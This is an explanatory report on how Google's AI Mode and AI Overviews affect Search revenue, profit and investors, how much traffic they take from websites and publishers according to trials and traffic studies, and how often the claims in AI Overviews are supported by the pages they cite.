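AI Mode's effect on Google's revenue depends on how much its queries earn and how many ordinary searches they displace. A query that earns less than average can still add revenue if it doesn't replace an ordinary search.

Suppose people make N queries in AI Mode. An ordinary query earns v, and an AI Mode query earns a fraction of that, r. A share of the AI Mode queries, d, each displace one ordinary query. Google gains N × r × v from AI Mode and loses N × d × v from ordinary Search, so its revenue changes by:

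N × v × (r − d)

Google gains if r is larger than d and loses if r is smaller. The next table again uses invented numbers. Without AI Mode, people make 100 ordinary queries worth 1 each. With it, they make 20 AI Mode queries worth 0.4 each.

| Share of AI Mode queries that displace an ordinary one | Total queries | Total revenue | Revenue per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 108 | 0.90 |
| 40% | 112 | 100 | 0.89 |
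| 50% | 110 | 98 | 0.89 |
| All | 100 | 88 | 0.88 |

Revenue per query is almost the same in every row, although Google gains 8% in the first row and loses 12% in the last. A fall in average revenue per query, which is roughly what investors learned about in October, is therefore weak evidence about whether AI Mode is costing Google money.

Ordinary searches differ in value, but the formula treats them all the same. If AI Mode mainly displaced questions about history or homework, which rarely attract ads, Google would lose very little. In the 50% row, total revenue would be 103 instead of 98 if the displaced searches were worth half the average. But one AI Mode query can replace several ordinary searches. If each of the ten displacing queries replaced two searches of average value, revenue would fall to 88.

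If Schindler is right that most AI Mode queries are incremental, and each of the others replaces one ordinary search, then d is below 0.5. Lower monetization means r is below 1. Google hasn't given a more precise value for either, so the effect could be positive or negative.

His two statements may imply a tighter limit. If AI Mode reduced revenue in the third quarter, r must have been smaller than d, and an AI Mode query must have earned less than half as much as an ordinary one. But Schindler may have meant only that AI Mode had added many queries and little revenue, which would answer the analyst's question even if every AI Mode query brought in some extra money.

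The effect also depends on how much people use AI Mode. If each of a billion users asked ten questions a month, those questions would equal about 2.4% of Google's searches. With r at 0.4 and d at 0.5, AI Mode would then reduce Search revenue by 0.24%, or about $150 million a quarter. At that level of use, AI Mode could explain the whole $1.5 billion shortfall only if it earned nothing and every question displaced an average search. Heavier use could make the effect larger, but AI Mode seems unlikely to have been the main reason Google missed the forecast.

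Comparing revenue with the year before can also hide a benefit of AI Mode. Some people who use it might otherwise have asked ChatGPT, and Google would have earned nothing from those questions. Search revenue could fall after the launch of AI Mode and still be higher than it would have been without it.

### The earlier claim about AI Overviews

In 2025, Schindler told investors that AI Overviews earned at about the same rate as ordinary Search. Many people took this as a sign that AI answers would not hurt Google's business, so the October statement about AI Mode disappointed them.

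The two claims are compatible because an AI Overview leaves room for the usual ads above or below it, while AI Mode does not. Until late 2026, most AI Mode users outside the United States saw no ads in it. Equal earnings from AI Overviews were therefore not good evidence of how much AI Mode earned.

The 2025 claim is also hard to check. Google shows overviews for some kinds of search more than others, so the fair comparison is between what the same searches earn with and without an overview. Google does not appear to have published that comparison.

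That claim may no longer hold everywhere. After the October call, Bank of America's analysts wrote that Google had described the shift of traffic to AI Overviews as a small drag on growth, Lichtenberg reports. They thought the drag was probably larger outside the US, where Google had only begun to increase the number of ads in the summaries. The analysts may have been using "AI Overviews" loosely, since the Schindler remarks that Ehsan quotes are about AI Mode.

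The distinction between the two products matters more as Google joins them. A person who asks a follow-up question under an overview moves from a page that, by Google's account, earned as much as ordinary Search to one that earns less. If they would otherwise have scrolled down and clicked on an ad, Google loses that click.

### Why the gap might close

Google expects AI Mode to earn more as it adds advertising. Schindler told investors that the company was "taking our monetization footprint global for the first time." The third-quarter figures include no revenue from that expansion, which began four weeks after the quarter ended on 30 September.

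Showing ads to more people could greatly increase AI Mode's average revenue per query. Suppose a quarter of its queries came from places with ads and each of these earned 80% as much as an ordinary search, while the rest earned nothing. The average query would then earn 20% as much as an ordinary search. Extending ads to everyone on the same terms would raise that to 80%, even if nobody changed how they searched or clicked. The real increase would be smaller, because advertisers pay less per click in many of the countries Google is adding.

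Google went through something similar with smartphones. In the early 2010s, people began to search more on phones, which had less room for ads than computers and whose clicks sold for less. Google's average price per click fell for several years, which worried investors, but revenue kept growing because the number of clicks rose faster than the price fell. Phones also became better for shopping, and in 2013 Google changed its advertising system so that campaigns covered phones as well as computers by default. It is now taking a similar approach with AI Mode by making US campaigns eligible automatically.

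The comparison with mobile search is encouraging for Google, but AI Mode differs in two ways. Phones let people search on a bus or in a shop, where they had no computer, so many of those searches were clearly new. AI Mode is available on the same devices as ordinary Search, so its searches are more likely to replace ordinary ones. The second difference is that the results page on a phone was still a list of links with ads at the top, while AI Mode answers many questions without the person needing to click on anything.

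### Why it might last

AI Mode could continue to earn less if its users are further from buying something. Schindler said many of its queries were "upper funnel", meaning that they come from people who are still exploring what to buy. He presented this as an opportunity to reach new customers, but early questions usually lead to fewer immediate sales.

Advertisers bid more for clicks that are more likely to lead to a sale. A shop might make a profit of $100 on each pool vacuum cleaner before paying for ads. If one in 25 people who click after searching for "buy pool vacuum cleaner" buys one, the shop can afford up to $4 a click. If only one in 200 buys after asking why their pool is green, it can afford up to 50 cents. Google could show both people the same ad and still earn eight times as much from the first click.

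The second click may be worth more than it seems, because the person with the green pool might come back a week later and buy. A shop that credits a sale only to the last ad the customer clicked would miss this, so Google has a reason to persuade advertisers to count earlier clicks too. But the shop may then pay for two clicks to make one sale, and if it has to bid more for the earlier click, it will probably bid less for the later one.

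It is also unclear whether most AI Mode users are at an early stage of buying. A shopper who switches from ordinary Search to AI Mode to find which store has a tire in stock is close to buying, and an ad for that tire could be quite valuable.

In *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn't Follow*, Forrester (2026) is pessimistic, arguing that all but one of the reasons Google gave for the slowdown are temporary. The other causes should fade. A change in European customs rules lowers annual growth for about a year, until both periods being compared include it. AI Mode's lower earnings could last longer, but ads had reached so few of its users by September that the third quarter is a poor guide to what it will eventually earn.

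The next two quarters may not settle the matter, because Search revenue grew by 17% and then 19% in the same quarters a year earlier. Against those comparisons, growth could slow again even if AI Mode's earnings improve. US figures would be more useful, because Google has shown ads in AI Mode there the longest. If an AI Mode query in the US still earned much less than an ordinary search after another year of new ad formats, it would be difficult to attribute the difference to a lack of ads.

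### What an answer costs to produce

AI Mode's effect on profit also depends on its costs, since each answer takes more computing than an ordinary results page. Pichai said in July 2026 that engineering and hardware improvements had cut the cost of AI Mode responses to its lowest level since launch. He did not give the cost or say how far it had fallen.

Google's total spending on answers may still have grown. If the number of queries rose sixteenfold in AI Mode's first year and the cost of each answer halved, Google would have spent eight times as much. Google also changed the default model in November, so the July statement about the cost of an answer may be out of date.

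Lower costs can't always make up for lost revenue. In the earlier invented example, an ordinary query earns 4 cents and an AI Mode query earns 1.6 cents. If they cost 0.2 cents and 1 cent to answer, Google makes a profit of 3.8 cents on the ordinary query and 0.6 cents on the AI Mode query. If half of AI Mode queries displace an ordinary query, Google loses an average of 1.9 cents in profit from ordinary Search for each AI Mode query, and is 1.3 cents worse off overall. Halving the cost of an AI Mode answer would reduce that loss to 0.8 cents, and Google would still lose 0.3 cents if the answer cost nothing.

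If none of the queries replaced an ordinary search, AI Mode would be profitable in this example at either cost. The cost of an answer would then matter mainly for queries that attract no ads, such as a request for a poem, because Google loses whatever it spends on them.

### Capital spending and cash flow

Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on capital investments in the third quarter, up from $24 billion a year earlier. According to the Register article that Slashdot quotes, about two thirds of this went on servers and networking equipment and the rest on data centers. Free cash flow, the cash left from running the business after capital spending, fell from $24.5 billion to minus $9.1 billion.

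Alphabet does not say how much of this equipment serves AI Mode. Much of it is for Google Cloud, which rents computing to other companies and whose revenue rose 103% in the quarter, to $30.7 billion, so comparing the whole $51.4 billion with AI Mode's ad revenue would be wrong. AI Mode matters to this investment mainly because Search helps pay for it, and slower growth in Search would leave Alphabet with less cash to invest.

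Net income also fell, by 24%, mainly because Alphabet's investments in other companies lost value. Xinhua reported a loss of $8.7 billion on these investments, compared with a gain of $10.7 billion a year earlier. The Register instead suggested that infrastructure spending was responsible. Operating income, which excludes investment gains and losses, rose 30% to $40.6 billion, but a European fine of $3.5 billion had reduced the 2025 figure. Without the fine, the increase would have been about 17%.

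Operating income can rise while free cash flow is negative because accountants spread the cost of a server over the years it is in use. Alphabet pays for equipment when it buys it, but most of the cost of its 2026 purchases will reduce profits in later years. Google will therefore need more revenue from AI products in the next few years just to maintain its profit margins.

### How investors reacted

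Alphabet's shares closed at $324.89 on 28 October, before the results came out. The next day they fell 12.6% to $283.82, cutting the company's market value by about $482 billion. The previous record fall was 11.6% in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. This time, four out of five companies in the S&P 500 rose on the same day, according to Fortune's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026).

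The loss in market value was more than 300 times the shortfall in Search revenue. A share price reflects the profits investors expect over many years, so a small disappointment can have a large effect if it makes them doubt future growth. But investors learned about slower Search growth, the negative cash flow and lower earnings per share at the same time. The share price alone cannot be used to separate their effects, so news reports that attributed the whole fall to AI Mode were guessing.

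Jeffrey Wlodarczak, the chief executive of Pivotal Research, said pessimists would argue that this was the first quarter in which AI was "starting to seriously hurt their search business". Bank of America's Justin Post also expected the results to encourage the pessimists. According to Lichtenberg, Post estimated that the new share price valued Google's core search business at about ten times its annual earnings, compared with 13 times for energy companies and 18.7 times for the S&P 500. Such a low multiple usually means investors expect profits to grow slowly or shrink.

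Post lowered his target for Alphabet's shares from $430 to $380 because of the slowdown in Search. The new target was still about a third above their 29 October closing price, and he continued to recommend buying them.

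## What AI answers do to clicks on websites

People who find what they wanted to know in an AI answer may not visit the websites it came from. Publishers say they are losing readers as a result, which Google disputes. Two teams of researchers have run randomized trials, and one of the trials was designed to test AI Mode. Most other evidence is about AI Overviews, which are older, and it may not apply to AI Mode.

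### What counts as a click

In studies of search, a click is a visit to another page through a link on the results page. A zero-click search is one where the user follows no link, but studies differ on which links count.

Suppose a cyclist searches for "how to replace an inner tube". From the results page she opens a video on YouTube, which Google owns, and then gets directions to a bike shop from Google Maps, without visiting any website outside Google.

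| Links that count | Clicks | Zero-click search? |
|---|---|---|
| Websites outside Google | 0 | Yes |
| Websites outside Google, and YouTube | 1 | No |
| Websites outside Google, YouTube and Maps | 2 | No |

A cycling magazine with its own guide to inner tubes gets no visit in any of these rows. The person who made the video does gain a viewer and perhaps some advertising revenue, so there are reasons both to count YouTube and to leave it out. The cyclist may also be perfectly happy. Researchers call it "good abandonment" when people get what they need from the results page and leave, as Lazuk (2026) explains in *Examining New Research*.

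A change in clicks can be given in percentage points or as a percentage, and the two are easy to confuse. If the share of searches that lead to a click falls from 40% to 30%, that is a drop of 10 percentage points, but websites lose a quarter of their visits from the same number of searches.

### A week with AI Mode for every search

The best evidence on AI Mode comes from an experiment by Stephanie Wang, Jeffrey Gleason, Yakov Bart, Christo Wilson and Danaé Metaxa, published in August 2026. According to Search Engine Journal's *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both*, they recruited 1,100 people in the US who used Chrome and had Google as their main search engine. The team observed everyone for three days, then assigned them at random to one of three groups for a week. One group used standard Google, another used Google with AI Overviews hidden, and the third used AI Mode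 for nearly every search.

This table shows how the AI Mode group differed from the group with standard Google:

| Measure | Effect of AI Mode |
|---|---|
| Searches leading to a click on an outside website | Down 18.8 percentage points |
| Search sessions per day | Down 0.92, from an average of 4.0 |
| Average length of a session | Up 0.43 minutes (26 seconds) |
| Participants who clicked through to a news site | Down 12.5 points |
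| Participants who clicked through to Reddit | Down 21.2 points |
| Participants who clicked through to Wikipedia | Down 9.9 points |
| Participants who used Bing, DuckDuckGo or Yahoo | Up 11.2 points |

The 95% confidence interval for the first result runs from 15.3 to 22.2 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The traffic lost from a fall of 18.8 points depends on the share of searches that led to a click before. Websites would lose about 31% of their visits per search if that share had been 60%, and 47% if it had been 40%.

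Websites also lost visits because people searched less. Sessions fell by about 23%, and Lazuk reports that AI Mode did not increase searches per session. Someone who used to make 100 searches and click through from 40 of them might now make 77 and click through from 16. Some of the missing searches probably went to Bing and other rivals, which would also have sent some visitors to websites.

People in the AI Mode group gave Google lower ratings for trust, satisfaction and usefulness, and felt less in control of their searches. Of the 309 who answered an open question about the experience, 47 said they had trouble reaching specific websites. One complained that when they entered a site's name, AI Mode "would tell me about the website instead."

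That complaint points to the main difficulty in applying these results to ordinary life. The AI Mode group had to use AI Mode even for searches where most people wouldn't choose it, such as finding their bank's login page. AI Mode accounted for only 0.6% of participants' searches before the experiment, but 94.7% of the AI Mode group's searches during it. On standard Google, a search for a login page nearly always ends in a click, so including such searches could make AI Mode look more harmful to websites than it is when people choose it freely. People who choose AI Mode for a question may also never have intended to click.

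The experiment has other limits. A week is too short to show how people's habits would develop, and the participants were younger, more educated and further to the left politically than Americans in general. AI Mode showed them no ads during the experiment, in March 2026. The researchers expect the results for clicks and satisfaction to change once AI Mode shows ads.

The study used software to hide AI Overviews from one group. Google changed its page partway through, and after that about half of the overviews got past the software. Among people in that group for whom the hiding worked, click-through rose by 8.8 points. The comparison for AI Mode did not depend on hiding anything. The standard group still saw AI Overviews, so the 18.8-point loss in click-through is in addition to any caused by the overviews.

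### Removing AI Overviews from the page

For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 American desktop users in January 2026 and recorded their browsing for two weeks through a Chrome extension. For 374 of them, the extension deleted each AI Overview before it appeared and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google's normal page, and the extension redirected searches by the remaining 295 to AI Mode.

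The extension could also tell when Google would have shown an overview to someone in the group without them. This allowed Agarwal and Sen to compare like with like:

| | With AI Overviews | AI Overviews removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches that triggered an overview** | | |
| Organic clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Zero-click searches | 72% | 54% |
| **Searches that did not** | | |
| Organic clicks per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
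| Zero-click searches | 50% | 47% |

When a search triggered an overview, the overview cut organic clicks by 38% (from 0.61 to 0.38) and made a zero-click search 33% more likely (from 54% to 72%). On the other searches, where the two groups saw the same page, the small differences could be due to chance. If the gap came from differences between the people in the two groups, it should have appeared on those searches too. PPC Land reports that a June revision of the paper put the two effects at 39.8% and 34.5%.

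These figures apply only to searches with an overview, which made up about 42% of searches in the study. Averaged over all searches, organic clicks fell from about 0.62 to 0.53 per search, a loss of roughly 16%. That loss will grow if Google shows overviews on more searches, even if the effect of each overview stays the same. *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026) and several news reports shortened the result for searches with an overview to a 40% cut in publishers' clicks, which sounds like a loss of 40% of all their traffic from Google.

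The two trials agree fairly well on AI Overviews. Agarwal and Sen found that overviews raised the zero-click rate by 18 points on 42% of searches, or 7 to 8 points across all searches. Wang's team found a difference of 8.8 points.

Nearly all the lost clicks were due to overviews at the top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared. Removing those raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, while removing overviews from lower positions made no difference. The first organic result gained the most, rising from 0.12 to 0.23 clicks per search, so it had been getting about half the visits it would have had without an overview above it. But Google doesn't place overviews at random, so the kinds of question involved may explain part of the difference between high and low positions.

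Both groups averaged 0.02 ad clicks per search, though ad clicks were so rare that a small effect could have gone undetected. If the result is right, AI Overviews reduce visits from unpaid links without reducing Google's own income from the page. That fits Google's statement to investors in 2025 that searches with overviews earned about as much as those without.

The participants did not seem to miss the overviews. More than 95% of both groups either noticed no change to Google or weren't sure, and the two groups gave similar ratings for the quality of the results and the ease of finding information. This is some evidence against the idea that overviews make up for lost clicks by making search much better. But a survey after two weeks is an imprecise way to measure convenience, because people may not remember saving ten seconds on a search.

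This trial's results for AI Mode are less reliable because many people in that group uninstalled the extension, and others installed a second one that forced Google to show a plain page of links. Those who remained were probably the people who minded AI Mode least, so Agarwal and Sen call this part of their study exploratory. The group made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.53 on standard Google, according to PPC Land, and reported lower satisfaction. Wang's team got results in the same direction, and their evidence is stronger because they found no sign that people were more likely to drop out of their AI Mode group.

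### Search traffic to Wikipedia

Trials like these follow about a thousand people for a week or two. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan of the University of Washington studied visits to about half a million Wikipedia articles over 13 months. They compared English articles, which have many American readers, with German and French versions of the same articles, because AI Overviews reached the US in May 2024 but most of Europe only in 2025.

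The table shows average monthly visits per article from search engines. English has two rows because slightly different sets of articles exist in German and French.

| Edition | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (articles also in German) | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |
| English (articles also in French) | 4,305 | 3,625 | −15.8% |
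| French | 578 | 511 | −11.5% |

Search traffic fell in all three languages, so AI Overviews can't explain the whole decline in English. If the English articles had followed the German ones, they would have kept 89.2% of their traffic. They kept 84.3%, which is 5.45% less. The same calculation with the French articles gives 4.82%. The researchers estimate that English Wikipedia lost about 100 million visits a month.

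This method, called difference-in-differences, depends on the assumption that English traffic would have moved in step with German and French traffic without AI Overviews. The three had moved closely together in the five months before the launch, which supports the assumption but can't prove it. If Americans had taken up ChatGPT faster than Germans in the summer of 2024, for example, some of the measured effect would come from ChatGPT rather than Google. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google objects to using referrals as a measure.

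The 5% and 38% effects are not directly comparable, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's readers are in the US and Google showed overviews on only some of their searches. If the entire loss came from American readers, it would be about 14% of their visits, close to the 16% that Agarwal and Sen's figures imply for all searches. The true American figure is probably lower, because Google introduced overviews in other countries during the second half of 2024. The study ends before AI Mode existed.

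Some sites may gain from AI answers. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) found that AI Overviews increased the number of comments on Reddit by about 12%. Google's summaries often cite Reddit, and people who discover a discussion that way may join it. AI Mode then reversed most of the increase. Comments don't measure clicks directly, but the reversal is consistent with Wang's team's finding that Reddit lost more visitors to AI Mode than news sites or Wikipedia did.

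### What 900 Americans clicked on

The most widely quoted statistic about AI Overviews is that people hardly ever click on the sources cited in them. It comes from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, which tracked the browsing of 900 adults throughout March 2025. Pew published its findings that July, and Fortune (2025), among others, covered them. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), also by Pew researchers, reanalyzes the same data. The two publications are therefore one piece of evidence, although they are sometimes presented as two.

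| What people did after seeing the results page | With an AI Overview | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked on a source cited in the overview | 1% | Does not apply |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Overviews appeared on about 18% of searches, compared with 42% in Agarwal and Sen's trial ten months later. The samples differ, but Google had probably started showing Overviews more often.

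The table shows an association, since nobody assigned these people to see overviews. Google tends to show overviews for questions that a few sentences can settle, and people may be less likely to click after such questions even without an overview. The differences remained after the Pew researchers adjusted for the length and form of the query and for each person's habits, but the researchers make no claim about cause.

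When Agarwal and Sen's extension hid the overviews, people averaged 0.61 clicks on the kinds of search that would have had one and 0.66 on the others. At least among their participants, the overviews therefore seem to account for most of the gap in clicks between searches with and without them, and differences between the questions for only a small part.

The 1% figure is probably somewhat too low. Pew's researchers collected the results pages in April, up to six weeks after the searches, and Google may have cited different sources by then. They also checked only the first three links in each overview. Google has since redesigned its links more than once, so the rate may have changed. Even if the rate were three times as high, 97 out of 100 visits to an overview would lead to no click on a source.

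Smaller studies of AI Mode have found something similar. In a usability study of 250 tasks, Growth Memo found that the median number of clicks on outside websites was zero and people stayed in AI Mode in about three quarters of sessions. For *The Funnel's New Gatekeeper* (2026), Citation Labs watched 48 people draw up shortlists of products to buy. In AI Mode, 64% of them clicked on nothing, and 74% of the shortlists came straight from the AI's answer. Those who visited other websites mostly wanted to check a product they had already picked. Both firms advise companies on marketing, and their participants were carrying out set tasks, so these studies are weak evidence of how often people click in everyday use.

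### Why zero-click figures range from 22% to 68%

In the first four months of 2026, as many as 68% of Google searches in the US ended without a visit to a publicly available website. SparkToro calculated this using data from Similarweb, a company that estimates web traffic, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. In the Datos panel, the share of zero-click searches is about 22%.

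Much of the gap seems to come from what each count includes. A search can end without a visit to an outside website because the person does nothing more, types a new search, or goes to one of Google's own services. The 68% appears to cover all of these, and the 22% only the first. With invented numbers, the same 100 searches could produce both figures:

| What the person did next | Searches | Zero-click by the broad count | Zero-click by the narrow count |
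|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22 | Yes | Yes |
| Typed another search | 30 | Yes | No |
| Opened YouTube, Maps or another Google service | 16 | Yes | No |
| Visited an outside website | 32 | No | No |
| **Zero-click total** | | **68%** | **22%** |

Someone might search for restaurants, refine the search once, and then visit a restaurant's website. A broad count would record one of those two searches as zero-click, even though the person found what they wanted and a website got a visitor.

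Phones, which Datos leaves out, could add to the gap, but they can't be the main explanation. Tapping a result on a phone can open an app instead of a web page, and a panel that tracks only the browser may record no click. Agarwal and Sen studied only desktop users, and about 59% of searches in their standard Google group still led to no organic click. Their measure is broad, since it counts a search as zero-click even if the user clicked an ad.

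Neither percentage measures the effect of AI, because people have long searched Google for the weather, a spelling or a football score without needing to visit a website. In Agarwal and Sen's trial, about half of searches led to no organic click even when AI Overviews were hidden, and showing the overviews raised that share.

There are also signs that the fall in clicks has slowed. AdExchanger cites data from Semrush, a marketing software firm, showing that the zero-click rate for search terms with AI Overviews dropped from over 45% in January 2025 to 38% in October. *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026), by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, found that the 2025 decline in its data did not continue in the first two months of 2026. People may be learning to use the links. Google may also be adding overviews to more of the searches that usually lead to clicks, such as searches for a particular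 company. The average click rate would then rise even if overviews took as many clicks from each search as before.

### Google's case that websites are not losing out

Google disputes that its AI features harm websites. According to PPC Land, the company said that Pew's 2025 report used a flawed method and searches that were not typical. Google also argues that people search more, AI answers contain more links, the remaining clicks are better, total traffic is stable, and it still sends websites billions of clicks.

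Neither trial supports Google's claim that AI features lead people to search more. If they did, websites could get as many visits as before even with fewer clicks per search. Agarwal and Sen found that people with AI Overviews made no more searches than people without them. In the other trial, people required to use AI Mode had about 23% fewer search sessions. People might respond differently over a longer period or on their phones, which neither trial covered.

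People would also have to search much more to make up for the lost clicks. They would need to make 61% more searches with an overview to bring clicks back from 0.38 to 0.61 for every original search. Averaged over all searches, they would need to search about 18% more than they would have without AI Overviews. Google's recent growth in queries can't simply count toward that 18%, since searches were already growing before AI Mode.

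Google's second argument, that AI answers show a wider range of links than ordinary results, may well be true. But extra links help websites only if people click them, and in Pew's data people rarely did. Agarwal and Sen counted clicks on outside websites from anywhere on the page, including the overview, so the 38% loss they found already accounts for any clicks on the cited sources.

Links in AI answers matter for some websites. Southern (2026), in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*, describes a site that withdrew from the AI features to find out how many visitors they had been sending. The 21% estimate is much higher than the Pew figure would suggest. But it comes from only one site, and it may include people who would have visited anyway, because the site's ordinary listings may have gained some clicks after it withdrew.

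Google says the clicks websites still get are of higher quality because people who follow a link after reading a summary are more interested in the page. The trial data allow a fairly direct test of this claim. If AI Overviews removed mostly worthless clicks, people who saw no overviews should leave pages quickly more often. Agarwal and Sen checked how often people pressed the back button, how long they stayed on the page, and how many left within ten seconds without doing anything. According to PPC Land, none of the three differed meaningfully between the groups. Southern (2026) reported the same result in *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*.

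These measures don't show whether a visitor bought something or subscribed, so the remaining clicks could be worth more in ways the study didn't measure. To make up for a 38% fall in clicks, each remaining click would have to be worth 61% more. A newspaper paid per page load would benefit from more interested readers only if they also read more pages.

Google said in 2025 that it had "not observed significant drops in aggregate web traffic". 9to5Google contrasted this with an estimate from Similarweb, which tracks more than 100 million websites, that search traffic worldwide fell by about 15% in the year to June 2025. That estimate includes traffic from search engines other than Google. Google told The Economist, which had published the estimate, that it had seen no dramatic decline in outbound clicks, but it would not share its data.

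Even if Google published data showing that total clicks were stable, AI answers could still be hurting websites. The total would stay the same if Reddit gained a million visits and a thousand small blogs lost a thousand each. It could also stay the same because growth in searches offset a fall in clicks per search, and websites would then be worse off than they would have been without the AI features.

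The last part of Google's defense is that it sends "billions of clicks to websites daily". This is almost certainly true, but it would also be true after a very large fall. Google handles about 13.7 billion searches a day. Agarwal and Sen's figures imply 0.62 clicks per search without AI Overviews and 0.53 with them, which would be 8.5 billion and 7.3 billion clicks a day. If clicks fell by three quarters from 8.5 billion, Google would still send about 2.1 billion a day.

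Website owners can't check most of this. According to PPC Land, Google has given them reports since June 2026 on how often their pages appear in AI answers, but the reports don't show how many people clicked.

### Losses at publishers

Publishers' own figures are mostly worse than the trials would predict. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told the UK's Competition and Markets Authority that its click-through rates had fallen by up to 89% during 2025, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). That is the worst case, and traffic may not have fallen as far, because a page that loses most of its clicks from one search may still get most of its readers from others.

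Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and the company cut 21% of its staff, UCLA Anderson Review reports. But AI Overviews reached the US public only in May 2024, about two thirds of the way through that period, so some of the decline must have other causes, such as changes to Google's rankings or less interest in the news. Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026 and blamed the "decimation of search traffic".

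Chartbeat, whose software measures the audience of news sites, provides broader figures. Briefly's *Google's AI Referalls Tank, Sending Far Less Traffic to Online Publishers*, a summary of other reporting, reports that visits from Google Search fell by about 34% over a year. Small publishers lost about 60% of their search traffic, medium-sized ones 47% and large ones 22%. Large publishers may be better protected because many people search for them by name, and someone who types "New York Times" into Google wants the newspaper's website rather than a summary.

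AI Mode can have caused only a small part of these losses so far. If it handled 0.6% of searches, as it did among Wang's participants before their experiment, it could hardly have cut total clicks by more than about 1%, even if nobody followed a link in it. Its share of searches has probably grown since Google put a follow-up box under AI Overviews in May 2026. The results for AI Mode are more useful as a warning about what could happen to clicks if Google made it the normal way to search.

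AI Overviews could account for more, but probably not for a 34% fall on their own, since the trial figures imply a loss of about 16% across all searches. News sites may do worse than average, and the trials could not capture slower effects, such as readers who never discover a newspaper and so never become regular visitors. Publishers have also lost visitors for reasons unrelated to Google's AI.

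The growth of chatbots is another factor. Researchers at Bocconi University found that American households made 9.4% fewer traditional searches after they gained access to ChatGPT's search feature, according to Search Engine Journal. Visits from search engines fell by 32.8% for academic sites, 26.5% for reference sites and 13.4% for news sites, but hardly changed for online marketplaces. The researchers describe these differences but do not claim that ChatGPT caused each one. The pattern does suggest that websites are most at risk of losing visits when their main product is information that a few paragraphs can replace.

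Chatbots send publishers some visitors, but far fewer than publishers have lost. ChatGPT sent publishers 1.2 billion visits between September and November 2025, according to Similarweb figures cited by AdExchanger. That was 52% more than a year earlier, but only about 13 million a day, while Google reports sending websites billions of clicks. In Chartbeat's data, chatbots accounted for less than 1% of publishers' page views.

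## How often the answers and their citations are right

A sentence in an AI answer can pass or fail three separate tests: whether it is true, whether the cited page supports it (its claim fidelity), and whether that page is a reliable source. The New York Times' *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* describes an AI Overview that gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, as Jamaica's Daily Gleaner reported the next day. One of the pages the overview cited, a Facebook post by Marley's daughter Cedella about a visit, didn't mention when the museum opened.

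If the overview had given the right year but cited only that post, the sentence would be true but the citation would not support it. The table compares this case with other combinations, all invented.

| Statement | Cited page | True? | Supported? | Reliable source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1986 | Cedella Marley's Facebook post | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| It opened in 1986 | The Daily Gleaner's report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
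| It opened in 1987 | The Daily Gleaner's report | No | No | Yes |
| It opened in 1987 | A careless blog that gives 1987 | No | Yes | No |

Published error rates for Google's AI answers vary widely, partly because researchers have measured different things, which this table lists in separate columns. Most have tested only AI Overviews, not AI Mode.

### 98,020 claims and the pages cited for them

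In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) checked claim fidelity on a large scale. Every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, their software collected the searches that Google listed as trending in the US under 19 topics. It ran each one on Google from a data center in Virginia, using a browser with no search history.

Of the 55,393 queries, 13.7% produced an AI Overview. The rate was 64.7% for queries that began with a question word and 9.5% for the rest. It also varied by topic, from 3.5% for beauty and fashion to 46.1% for hobbies, with politics at 7.5% and health at 26.6%. More than half of the queries were about sport, and without them the overall rate would have been 17.8%.

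A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, then split the overviews into single factual claims, about 13 per overview, and compared each claim with the full text of the cited pages.

| Result | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| A cited page clearly supports it | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* |
| The cited pages support it in vaguer terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at around 10:30 p.m. |
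| The cited pages disagree | 1.4% | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* is from 2024 |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS |

The cited pages did not support 11.0% of claims, which is the sum of the last three rows and the paper's main result. They supported every claim in about 42% of the overviews and fewer than half in 2.7%.

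The 11% measures how often the cited pages didn't support a claim, not how often the claim was wrong. AXS may well have been selling Coachella tickets even though none of the cited pages mentioned it, and a claim that matches its source can still be wrong if the source is.

The figure may also be somewhat too high. The software could not read social media posts, and if those posts supported every claim they might have supported, the unsupported share would fall to 5.3%. Pages cited for weather forecasts had also often changed by the time the software opened them. The checking seems sound, since human reviewers agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts they examined. However, the step that split overviews into claims missed about 17% of the facts that people found in the overviews.

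Xu and colleagues ran their test between two model upgrades. AI Overviews had moved to Gemini 3 by February, and according to The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), Gemini 3 remained Google's most capable model until the I/O conference in May.

### The reliability of the sources

Xu and colleagues also scored the cited websites on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines ratings by experts and the public. Reuters scores 1, The New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. The sites cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the links on the first page of ordinary results. About 40% of the cited pages had no score.

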